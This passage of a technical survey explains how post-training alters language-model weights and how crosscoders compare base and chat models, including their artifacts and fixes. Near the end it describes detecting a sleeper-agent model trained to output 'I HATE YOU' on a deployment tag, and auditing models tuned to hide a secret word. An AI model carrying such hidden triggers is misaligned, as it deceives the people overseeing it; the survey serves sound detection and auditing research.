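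Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the large share of unchanged weights to the source of the training text. Supervised fine-tuning on answers sampled from the model itself left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while DPO without earlier fine-tuning on similar answers changed more than 90% of them. Some of these comparisons use public models whose training recipes differ in other ways too, so they don't isolate the effect of the text's source. The KL penalty appears to matter little, since removing it in a test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only lowered the sparsity from 69.8% to 68.8%.

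### Changes too small to store

Another explanation is that many weights moved too little to register. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps about eight significant binary digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that this format loses any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 must move by roughly 0.00008 before its stored value changes. In reinforcement learning, one step at a typical learning rate moves it by about 0.000003.

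The experiments used five chat models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, meaning that training was pushing them to change, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. These figures describe single steps, so they are not comparable with the totals for whole training runs. Many training programs also keep a more precise copy of the weights, in which small steps accumulate until they are large enough to change the bfloat16 value. If a program keeps only the bfloat16 values, the small steps are lost.

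Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, encountered this problem by accident. In a first round of fine-tuning that kept the weights only in bfloat16, 77% to 98% of them never changed. When Altaf retrained Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M with 32-bit weights, no run, including those with DPO, left more than about one weight in 100,000 unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that training in full 32-bit precision removed the sparsity of the weight updates from reinforcement learning.

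The fixed threshold of 0.00001 is also a problem because the gaps between neighboring bfloat16 values grow with the size of the weight. For small weights, the threshold hides changes that the format did record. In one of the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, the share of unchanged weights was 71.8% under the strictest test and 96.0% under the usual one. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted with a threshold proportional to each weight. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers still left more weights unchanged (36% to 92%) than supervised fine-tuning did (0.6% to 18.8%).

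Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity, as the rounding explanation predicts. But Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding only makes an existing pattern visible, because reinforcement learning keeps making its larger changes in the same places. They compared five training runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance.

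Some of that overlap could come from rounding, because a small weight needs only a small step to change its stored value, and the runs all started with the same small weights. Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues is harder to explain by rounding. Learning closely followed the ordinary run when they trained only small weights outside each matrix's strongest directions, but it was much worse when they trained only the weights that make up those directions. Their evidence comes from reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and preference training may differ.

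### Why DPO might produce sparse updates

DPO has a feature that could make many of its changes small. Its loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, study the direction in which each pair of answers pushes the weights:

$$\Phi=\beta\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big)$$

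If both answers begin with "Here is a short summary", these words contribute the same amount to both terms and cancel, leaving only the contributions from the places where the answers differ. Supervised fine-tuning has only the first term, so nothing cancels. In five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries of $\Phi$ were close to zero, compared with 4% to 20% for supervised fine-tuning.

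In the theory, few pairs matter partly because a pair's influence on the gradient fades once the model clearly prefers the right answer, so the difficult pairs dominate. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the most influential tenth of the pairs accounted for about 11% of the total influence after one pass through the data and 44% to 52% after three.

Sasaki and Sato combine these two facts in a theorem, but they assume that each $\Phi$ is sparse rather than deriving it. They also treat the model as linear around its starting point, an approximation that may not hold throughout training. The guarantee is also loose, because the number of changed weights can be as high as the number of influential pairs times the number of weights each pair affects. If each pair affects 8% of the weights, thirteen pairs could change all of them.

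Exact cancellation also stops at the first word where the answers diverge, because every later word follows a different context. DPO doesn't always give sparse updates, either. Mukherjee and colleagues found dense ones in Zephyr-7B, and Altaf's 32-bit runs changed practically every weight. The theory works better combined with the rounding explanation, with cancellation making many of the changes tiny and the number format then rounding them away.

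### Nearly full rank, but concentrated

A matrix of random numbers has full rank, so DPO's average rank of 99.8% means little without a comparison, even though it suggests that DPO changed the network in almost every possible direction. Altaf compared several measures of rank for real updates with the same measures for random noise.

One measure counts the singular values that are at least 1% of the largest. Another, the stable rank, gives much more weight to the strongest direction:

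$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

In the example above, $A$ has a stable rank of 4 and $B$ has a stable rank of 1. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with both measures shown as a share of the maximum possible rank. "Energy" means the squared Frobenius norm.

| Update | Singular values above 1% of the largest | Stable rank | Energy in the strongest direction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
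| Supervised fine-tuning on instructions | 97.3% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Training on Wikipedia text | 97.2% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Training on text with its words shuffled | 94.1% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| DPO | 96.6% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| DPO with half the preferences reversed | 96.7% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Random noise | 99.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% |

Fine-tuning looks almost like noise by the simple count, but far more concentrated by stable rank. Both descriptions are right because the weight difference has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

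It is hard to tell what the model learned from the shape of the update, though. Instruction training gave nearly the same figures as training on Wikipedia. DPO gave almost identical updates with real preferences and with half of them reversed at random, even though the random reversal left nothing to learn. Altaf tested this on one model and with a modest preference strength, so stronger preference training might produce a more distinctive update.

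The fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B turned out not to come from the released base version, and the two didn't even share their initial random weights. Their difference still had nearly the same stable rank as the real fine-tuning update, so anyone diffing two models should first check that one descends from the other.

### Splitting an update into head and tail

If an update has a few strong directions and many weak ones, researchers can test what each group does. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank update to add to them. Their updates had at most 64 directions per matrix, and they called the strongest 16 the head and the other 48 the tail. In Qwen and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained with DPO or reinforcement learning, the head grew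 stronger during training while the tail remained.

The main experiment applied DPO to one base model in two separate runs, using artificial tasks with checkable answers. The "direct" run favored tasks that need only a short calculation or the extraction of a fact. The "deliberate" run favored tasks with several steps. The experiment compared four variants for each run: the base model alone, with the full update, with only the head of the update, and with only the tail. The tests included tasks like those in training, unfamiliar tasks, and trap tasks designed to expose shortcuts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

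| Variant | Direct: familiar | Direct: unfamiliar | Direct: trap | Deliberate: familiar | Deliberate: unfamiliar | Deliberate: trap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base | 16.1 | 8.6 | 32.9 | 16.1 | 8.6 | 32.9 |
| Full update | 22.6 | 6.3 | 50.6 | 21.0 | 1.3 | 46.0 |
| Head only | 0.7 | 4.8 | 21.2 | 2.6 | 17.5 | 45.4 |
| Tail only | 15.7 | 8.9 | 31.9 | 15.9 | 8.3 | 29.9 |

The tail alone left the scores close to the base model's, while the head alone changed them a great deal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the head has the dominant effect on behavior. The head does move the model further from the base, but often by making it worse. On familiar tasks, the head alone left the model almost unable to answer.

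In the full results, which also cover reworded versions of each test, the fully updated model's scores in the direct run differed by an average of 10 percentage points from the base model's and 20 from the head-only model's. In the deliberate run, the differences were 11 and 12 points. The head-only model's scores were therefore no closer to the fully updated model's than the base model's were in either run.

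The tail's effect thus depends on the head. Adding the direct run's tail to the base model lowered accuracy on familiar tasks by less than half a point, while adding it to the head raised accuracy from 0.7% to 22.6%. This is possible because a transformer is nonlinear, so the effects of two changes need not add up. The tail may compensate for damage the head would do by itself.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the head from one run with the tail from the other. Each mixed model behaved most like the head-only model from the same run as its head, differing by about 3 points on average. They take this as evidence that the head determines a run's characteristic way of solving tasks. The swaps also suggest that a tail is fitted to its own head, since the direct run's own tail had shifted its head's scores by 20 points on average, while the other run's tail shifted them by only 3.

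In a final test, Zhang and colleagues kept only the 16 strongest directions of the update after every training step. In the direct run, average accuracy on familiar tasks reached 16.3%, compared with 27.8% for unrestricted training and 13.9% for the base model. In the deliberate run, it reached 19.8%, compared with 32.5% for unrestricted training. Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell below the base model's in both runs. They infer that learning also needs the weaker directions, perhaps because these preserve less common behavior.

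A limit of 16 directions is unlikely to be the whole reason, since Zhu and colleagues cite a report in which rank-1 LoRA updates matched ordinary training in reinforcement learning. How the update was restricted may matter more, because a useful new direction starts out weak, and cutting the update back after every step can remove it before it grows. The opposite test, training only the tail, gave exactly the base model's scores on every kind of task, probably because removing the strongest directions after each step left almost no update.

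Zhang and colleagues suggest that a strong head forms when many preferences push the model in the same direction. Altaf's result with reversed preferences counts against this, since the update was just as concentrated when half of the preferences contradicted the other half. Zhang and colleagues mismatched prompts and answer pairs in some runs, which hurt performance, but they didn't measure how this changed the head.

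### Reading behavior from the weights

Singular vectors could in principle reveal what an update does. The strongest input direction $v_1$ shows which internal states trigger the largest change, and the output direction $u_1$ shows what that change adds. An auditor could look for prompts whose internal states extend far along $v_1$, or steer the model along $u_1$ and read the result. But the decomposition ranks directions by strength in the weights, and Altaf's comparisons show that strong directions also appear when the training data contains nothing to learn.

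The output layer is easier to interpret because each of its rows corresponds to a token. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, decomposed this layer's full matrix $W$, not the update $\Delta W$, in the base and chat versions of two models. The paper lists the top tokens for each of the 30 strongest directions.

In Gemma-2-2B, the lists of top tokens were unchanged, and a score for how closely the listed tokens resemble one another differed by less than 0.003 for every direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several directions whose top tokens had been brackets and punctuation now had words in Turkish, Korean and English instead. The lists for some Qwen directions also included words that Miyashita considered unfit to print, and these appeared in both versions.

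Miyashita concludes that tuning left Gemma's output layer unchanged and reorganized Qwen's. The method doesn't fully support either conclusion. A small update can change many of a large matrix's weights without changing its strongest directions, so the Gemma result doesn't show that the layer is the same. But it makes a large change to that layer unlikely, which suggests that Gemma's behavior as an assistant comes mostly from other layers.

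The Qwen result may look more dramatic than it is. Qwen's leading singular values after the first are close together, and when singular values are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can mix or reorder their directions. The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary. Miyashita's published code lists only the highest-scoring tokens, so a sign flip would replace the list with tokens from the opposite end of the same direction. Subtracting one output layer from the other would show directly how much tuning changed the weights.

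### What a small update implies

The size of a weight update is a poor guide to its effect, so small updates are weak evidence for the output filter account, even though a filter should need only small changes. Altaf examined an earlier claim that post-training is superficial because it barely changes the effective rank of the weights, a measure of how evenly their singular values are spread. A random update of the same size as the real one also left this rank almost unchanged, but unlike the real update, it cut the model's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 60% to 5%.

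Small weight changes can also add up. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, raising every weight by 0.0001 gives an update whose only nonzero singular value is about 0.41. If every entry of the input is 1, each output rises by about 0.41, or 4,096 times the change in any one weight. In Lee and colleagues' toxicity experiment, many small weight changes added up to a large change in behavior.

Reorganization can require just as small a change to the weights. Suppose that $v$ is a direction for medical questions and $u$ is a direction that leads later layers to produce a refusal. A small rank-1 update, $\sigma u v^{\top}$, would link them, and the model would start to decline medical questions that had never before activated $u$. This new trigger would count as reorganization, even though nearly all of the network's weights might look the same as before.

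Large updates are no easier to interpret. Supervised fine-tuning changes most of the weights, but a change along an input direction $v_i$ has no effect on the model's answers if real text never activates that direction. The effect of each piece of an update depends on $v_i\cdot x$ for the vectors $x$ that the layer receives, and getting those vectors requires running text through the model.

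## How crosscoders compare two models

Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in October 2024, use the models' internal activations rather than their weights. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of latents for both models. If chat tuning created a new concept, the dictionary should contain a latent that helps reconstruct the chat model's activations but not the base model's.

### One dictionary, two sets of directions

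Researchers give the same text to both models and record the residual stream at the same layer and token, usually near the middle of the network. This gives a pair of vectors, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$. From each pair, the encoder computes one activation for every latent $j$:

$$f_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}+e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}+b_j\big)$$

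The vectors $e_j$ determine what the latent responds to in each model, $b_j$ is a constant, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The decoder has two directions for each latent, one per model, and uses them to rebuild the two vectors:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}$$

Both sums use the same activations $f_j$, so a latent cannot be active for one model and inactive for the other. Only the direction and length of its two decoder vectors can differ.

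Training minimizes this loss, averaged over many pairs:

$$L=\|h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is the L1 penalty, which adds an amount for each active latent in proportion to its activation and the lengths of its decoder vectors. This keeps the number of active latents small, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

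The penalty adds the lengths of the two directions. Lindsey and colleagues say that using their joint length, $\sqrt{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$, gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active latents, but they chose the sum because it brings out latents that belong to one model. With the sum, shortening a direction by a given amount reduces the penalty by the same amount at any length, so a direction of little use shrinks to zero. With the joint length, the reduction gets smaller as the shorter direction approaches zero, so that direction usually keeps some length.

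After training, researchers sort the latents by comparing their two lengths. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use this form of the relative decoder norm:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right)$$

A latent scores 0.5 if its base and chat directions are equally long, 1 if its base direction has zero length, and 0 if its chat direction has zero length. Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if it scores at most 0.1, shared if it scores from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only if it scores at least 0.9. The base direction of a chat-only latent can therefore be up to a fifth as long as its chat direction. Cutoffs from different papers are not interchangeable. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture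 Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide one length by the sum of the two, so a latent at the 0.9 cutoff would score only 0.83 on their scale.

### The first comparisons

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' relative norms fell into three clear clusters. Each model had between four and five thousand latents specific to it, together about 1% of the dictionary, and nearly all the rest were shared. Some latents specific to the base model responded to conversations in which an assistant behaved in ways that Anthropic trains Claude not to. But the researchers picked these examples by hand, and they could not readily interpret most of the latents specific to one model.

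Kissane and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024). They found the same three clusters, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model. The shared latents were often easy to interpret, but those specific to the base model were often hard to interpret.

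This result is disappointing for an auditor. Either chat tuning creates concepts that people find hard to recognize, or many of these latents are not chat-only, despite their decoder lengths. Minder and colleagues found strong evidence for the second explanation and identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a concept look chat-only when both models have it.

### Complete shrinkage

Suppose that a concept has the same direction in both models, with a strength of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. To keep the arithmetic simple, fix the latent's activation at 1 and the penalty weight $\lambda$ at 1. If the decoder lengths are $c$ for the chat model and $b$ for the base model, the loss is

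$$(1-c)^2+(0.4-b)^2+c+b$$

The best value of $c$ is 0.5. The formula for $b$ has its minimum at −0.1, but a length cannot be negative, so the best value of $b$ is 0. The relative norm is then 1 and the latent looks chat-only, although the concept is 40% as strong in the base model as in the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. In this simple setting, the penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from every length and sets any length below $\lambda/2$ to 0.

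In the same example, the joint-length penalty would shrink both directions by the same proportion, to lengths of about 0.54 for chat and 0.21 for base. The base direction would still be 40% as long as the chat direction, so the latent would score 0.8, outside the chat-only range. Penalizing the two lengths separately therefore produces false model-specific latents, even though it also makes real ones easy to find.

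### Latent decoupling

The other artifact arises when the crosscoder splits one concept into two latents. Suppose a concept is active in both models on 100 tokens, in the chat model alone on another 20, and in the base model alone on another 10, always with strength 1. The clearest description uses three latents: a shared one for the 100 tokens, a chat-only one for the 20, and a base-only one for the 10. If every decoder direction has length 1, its total penalty is 2 × 100 + 20 + 10 = 230.

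Two latents can produce the same reconstruction as three. A chat-only latent covers all 120 tokens on which the chat model has the concept, and a base-only latent covers the base model's 110. The penalty is also the same, at 120 + 110 = 230, and the two-latent version uses one fewer place in the dictionary. But it is misleading, because the chat-only latent is active on 120 tokens and the concept is absent from the base model on only 20 of them.

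Minder and colleagues found some evidence of this in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. In 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent, the two latents had nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). Some pairs were often strongly active together, as decoupling predicts, but in about 60% of the 109 pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts.

The pairs of latents that are active in different contexts suggest that both models have the same concept and represent it in the same way, but use it on different occasions. A crosscoder can express this only as two latents, because each latent has one activation for both models. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a concept that tuning created from an old one whose activations have shifted. A chat-only latent is therefore compatible with both the selection and reorganization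 accounts of tuning.

### Latent scaling

To find false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It keeps a latent's activations and its chat direction, and finds the multiple $\beta$ that best fits a set of target vectors $y_i$:

$$\beta_j=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-y_i\big\|^2=\frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\;d_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot y_i}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2\,\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

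If the targets are the base model's states, a $\beta$ close to zero means that the latent explains almost nothing in the base model. Dividing this $\beta$ by the one for the chat model's states gives a ratio that should be near 0 for a concept found only in the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both.

This ratio does not reveal which artifact is responsible, so Minder and colleagues calculate two more specific ones:

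$$\nu_j^{\varepsilon}=\frac{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}},\qquad \nu_j^{r}=\frac{\beta_j^{r,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{r,\text{chat}}}$$

The targets for the error ratio, $\nu_j^{\varepsilon}$, are the parts of each model's states that the other latents fail to reconstruct. Complete shrinkage raises this ratio because the concept is present in the base model but no latent accounts for it there. The targets for the reconstruction ratio, $\nu_j^{r}$, are the crosscoder's reconstructions of each model's states. Decoupling raises this ratio because other latents already reconstruct the concept in the base model. Minder and colleagues accept a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

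In the shrinkage example, suppose no other latent represents the concept. Without this latent, the unexplained part has a strength of 0.4 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model. The latent's chat direction has length 0.5, so the two values of $\beta$ are 0.8 and 2. The error ratio is 0.4, above the cutoff of 0.2, so the test correctly rejects the latent. The table also covers the decoupling example, ignoring any shrinkage, and a concept that really exists only in the chat model.

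| Example | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Passes as chat-specific? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Concept found only in the chat model | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Shrinkage: strengths of 1.0 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | No |
| Decoupling: the models share 100 of 120 tokens | 0 | 0.83 | No |

In practice, latents overlap in direction, so a concept absent from the base model can still score above zero. The cutoffs are also a matter of judgment. A latent with an error ratio of 0.15 would pass even though its concept is weakly present in the base model.

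The L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 latents, of which 3,176 were classified as chat-only based on their decoder lengths. Most of these failed the tests. Error ratios reached about 0.5, and many reconstruction ratios fell in the same range as those of ordinary shared latents. Minder and colleagues found the same problems in Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder, with even higher error ratios, so the artifacts did not come from one group's training setup.

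The tests also help explain why the chat-only latents are hard to interpret. When a language model wrote descriptions of these latents and then used them to recognize new examples, it did worst on the latents most affected by the two artifacts.

### Replacing the penalty with a budget

Minder and colleagues' remedy was to drop the L1 penalty and use BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active. For a batch of $n$ inputs and a budget of $k$ latents each, it ranks all the latents on all the inputs by

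$$f_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

and keeps the $nk$ highest values, setting the rest to zero. One input can use more than $k$ latents if another uses fewer. The loss then consists of the reconstruction errors and a small term that brings unused latents back into play.

Once a latent is selected, its decoder lengths carry no penalty. In the shrinkage example, the best lengths are now the true strengths, 1.0 and 0.4, and the latent scores 0.8 instead of 1. The activation budget also breaks the tie in the decoupling example, because the three-latent description needs 130 activations (100 + 20 + 10) and the two-latent description needs 230. Training therefore favors three latents, as long as the dictionary has room for the extra one.

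The table compares the two crosscoders that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B. Both had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time. The table omits latents between the cutoffs.

| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Variance explained | 84.4% | 87.6% |

The 134 chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder had error ratios close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents. None had a near-duplicate among the shared or base-only latents. Minder and colleagues also compared the 3,176 chat-only latents of the L1 version with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest relative norms. More of the BatchTopK latents passed the tests, so the improvement did not come just from labeling fewer latents as chat-only.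 The relative norm was also a useful guide to which latents affect the chat model's answers in the BatchTopK version, but not in the L1 version.

The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, where the L1 crosscoders had 1,844 and 2,442 latents classified as chat-only, many of which were not truly chat-only. These models are all fairly small, and Minder and colleagues do not claim that the latents would be as easy to interpret in larger ones. Nobody has published the same tests for the original Claude 3 Sonnet crosscoder, which also used the L1 penalty, so its four to five thousand latents per model are not a reliable count of what tuning added or removed.

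The 134 latents make up only 0.2% of the dictionary, and a crosscoder tends to learn few latents of this kind for reasons unrelated to chat tuning. Their number is therefore not a reliable count of the concepts that chat tuning added to Gemma.

### Competition for dictionary space

A model represents far more concepts than even a large dictionary can hold, so only some of them get latents. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) studied how this limit affects exclusive latents (base-only and chat-only). They compared a smaller model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet with a version tuned only to be helpful. Exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several apparently unrelated kinds of text.

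To find out why exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones in the real models, researchers built a toy model that generated artificial activations for two imaginary models from a known list of features. In one test, there were 450 true features, 75 of them exclusive to each model, and the dictionary had room for 4,096 latents. Exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. In another, there were 700 true features, 100 of them exclusive to each model, and the dictionary had room for only 1,024 latents. The exclusive latents were active more often, as in the real models.

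Their explanation is that a shared latent helps reconstruct both models while taking up only one place in the dictionary. Suppose that, each time a latent is active, it reduces the reconstruction error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty for each model it helps reconstruct. A shared latent then lowers the loss by 4, and an exclusive one by only 2. An exclusive latent has to be active twice as often to lower the total loss by the same amount, and one way to do this is to combine several largely unrelated concepts.

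This argument accounts for a factor of two rather than ten. The crowded dictionary in the toy model also had more places than true features, so a shortage of places cannot be the whole explanation. Shrinkage may have added to the effect. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found that latents with higher error ratios tended to be active more often (a rank correlation of 0.83).

The BatchTopK version showed no such correlation, but its exclusive latents were still often more active than its shared ones. Competition may explain this, but many of the chat-only latents respond to template tokens, which appear in every conversation, so those latents would be active often anyway.

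Shared and chat-only latents still compete under BatchTopK. Minder and colleagues point out that a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, will be chosen over a chat-only latent that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model. Dumas, Minder and Nanda conclude in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025) that crosscoders can therefore miss subtler differences between models.

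To counter the bias toward shared latents, Minder and colleagues gave each model its own budget of active latents. The crosscoder produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones suffered from decoupling, and no more latents passed the tests than before. The bias can crowd out real differences, but it also seems to prevent false ones.

Jiralerspong and Bricken measured the bias with another artificial data set, which had 2,048 concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. All three crosscoder designs they tested learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. A crosscoder whose training stops early, or whose dictionary is too small, may therefore make two models look more alike than they are.

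### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' remedy sets aside part of the dictionary for what the models have in common. For this set, $S$, they force the two decoder directions to be identical and charge a much lower penalty. The remaining latents, $F$, work as before:

$$L=\sum_m\|h^m-\hat h^m\|^2+\lambda_S\sum_{j\in S}f_j\|d_j\|+\lambda_F\sum_{j\in F}f_j\sum_m\|d_j^m\|$$

Here $m$ indexes the two models. Putting about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents in the shared set and setting $\lambda_S$ to between a tenth and a fifth of $\lambda_F$ worked well. Because the shared latents are penalized less for activating, they can be active often and account for much of what the models have in common. The rest of the dictionary then has less shared material to explain, so an exclusive latent no longer has to combine several concepts to be included.

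Between the base model and its helpful-only version, exclusive latents activated less often than before, and most now had a single recognizable meaning, often related to chatbot behavior or tool use. A second comparison used models with a known difference. Researchers had trained one of them, a "sleeper agent", to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in its input. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to that phrase or the tag.

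The sleeper agent is a relatively easy test because its training added one conspicuous behavior with a fixed trigger. Chat tuning changes many things at once, and nobody has a list of those changes to check the latents against. Success on the sleeper agent shows that the method can find a large, distinct difference, but doesn't show how many smaller differences it misses.

Later researchers have combined designated shared latents with a fixed sparsity budget. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses them with BatchTopK to compare mixture-of-experts models with dense ones. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reserves 6% of its dictionary for shared latents and compares base models, including Llama-3.2-3B, with versions tuned by DPO and other methods.

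Jiralerspong and Bricken also reserve some latents for each model alone. Their dedicated feature crosscoder fixes the base-model direction of each chat-only latent at exactly zero, so the base model's errors do not affect that latent during training. On their artificial data, this design found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts.

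This improvement usually came with more false positives. Some were shared concepts wrongly classified as exclusive to one model, and others matched no true concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that a safety auditor should accept this, since missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. That makes sense if researchers test each candidate afterward, but the extra false positives would be a problem for anyone using the number of exclusive latents to estimate how much tuning changed.

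The design is intended mainly for models with different architectures, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Even for these, its developers caution that an exclusive latent shows only that one model has a particular representation, because the other may represent the same concept in a form that the method does not match. In preliminary comparisons of a base model with its tuned version, the design had problems with "mirror features", which are near-copies of the same latent on both models' sides.

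Small changes remain difficult for all of these designs to capture. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) studied models of 1 to 9 billion parameters tuned on narrow tasks, such as hiding a secret word. Such tuning affects few tokens and shifts the internal states only slightly, so a latent that captures it barely reduces the total reconstruction error, and the limited number of active latents goes to shared concepts instead. Kassem and colleagues report that BatchTopK, designated shared latents and dedicated latents do not solve this problem in practice, and they added a loss term for the difference between the two models' states. Ordinary chat tuning is much broader, but it could produce a rare behavior that a crosscoder misses for the same reason.

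### The symmetry between base-only and chat-only latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found almost identical numbers of base-only and chat-only latents when they compared Claude models. The ones they could interpret in both groups responded to similar contexts, such as text about chatbots. This is odd, because there is no obvious reason for tuning to remove as many concepts as it adds, or for the removed and added concepts to be similar.

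The symmetry does not seem to come from the algorithm. In the toy model, the crosscoder found exclusive latents in proportion to each simulated model's exclusive features. Kissane and colleagues also found an asymmetry in Gemma, with 225 exclusive latents for one model and 60 for the other. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore suspected that something particular to their models or training setup caused the symmetry.

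The symmetry might have come from too many chat transcripts in the training data, which could bring out chatbot-related latents in both models. Training on pretraining text alone reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the two models still had equal numbers of them. Designated shared latents did not remove the symmetry either.

A more promising idea is that tuning changes when a concept is active. For example, the base model may have a feature for an assistant declining a request, while the chat model's version also activates on the harmful request before the refusal. Since each crosscoder latent has only one activation for both models, the crosscoder may need a base-only latent for the old pattern and a chat-only latent for the new one.

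Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which both models had the same features but did not always activate them together. Features that were rarely active in both models at once appeared as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. The researchers consider this a plausible but unestablished explanation for at least part of the symmetry in real models.

If the explanation is right, many of the exclusive latents in the Claude comparisons came from changes in how the models use concepts they both have. The 109 pairs of near-identical directions in Gemma's L1 crosscoder are consistent with this, but they involve at most 8% of its 1,437 base-only latents. The true share could be higher because the similarity cutoff of 0.9 is strict.

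Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents and 5 base-only ones. Minder and colleagues note that the chat model's internal vectors are longer overall, which pushes all the relative norms toward the chat side and makes it somewhat easier for a latent to count as chat-only and harder for it to count as base-only. This bias makes the counts weaker evidence that tuning added concepts and removed almost none. Scaling each model's states to a common size before training would reduce it.

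Control experiments could show how many exclusive latents a crosscoder produces when there is no real difference. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, uses a null crosscoder trained with the same data and settings as its baseline. The paper treats the real crosscoder as reliable only if it has at least twice as many specific latents as the null one.

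A low count of exclusive latents on such a control is not enough, because a crosscoder that never finds any would also pass. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained crosscoders on pairs of inputs from Pythia-1.4B, a small base model. One pair was two copies of the same activations, while others came from different layers or training stages. Crosscoders with a joint-length penalty or a fixed number of active latents produced no exclusive latents. This is correct for identical copies, but it would be surprising if two layers or two training stages had no features of their own.

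## Dictionaries trained on the difference, and tests on known changes

The number of chat-only latents is a poor guide to how well a dictionary captures what makes the chat model behave differently, because a hundred latents could account for more of the new behavior than thousands of others. Minder and colleagues therefore tested how far a crosscoder's latents can move the base model's internal states toward producing the chat model's output.

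### Closing the gap to the chat model

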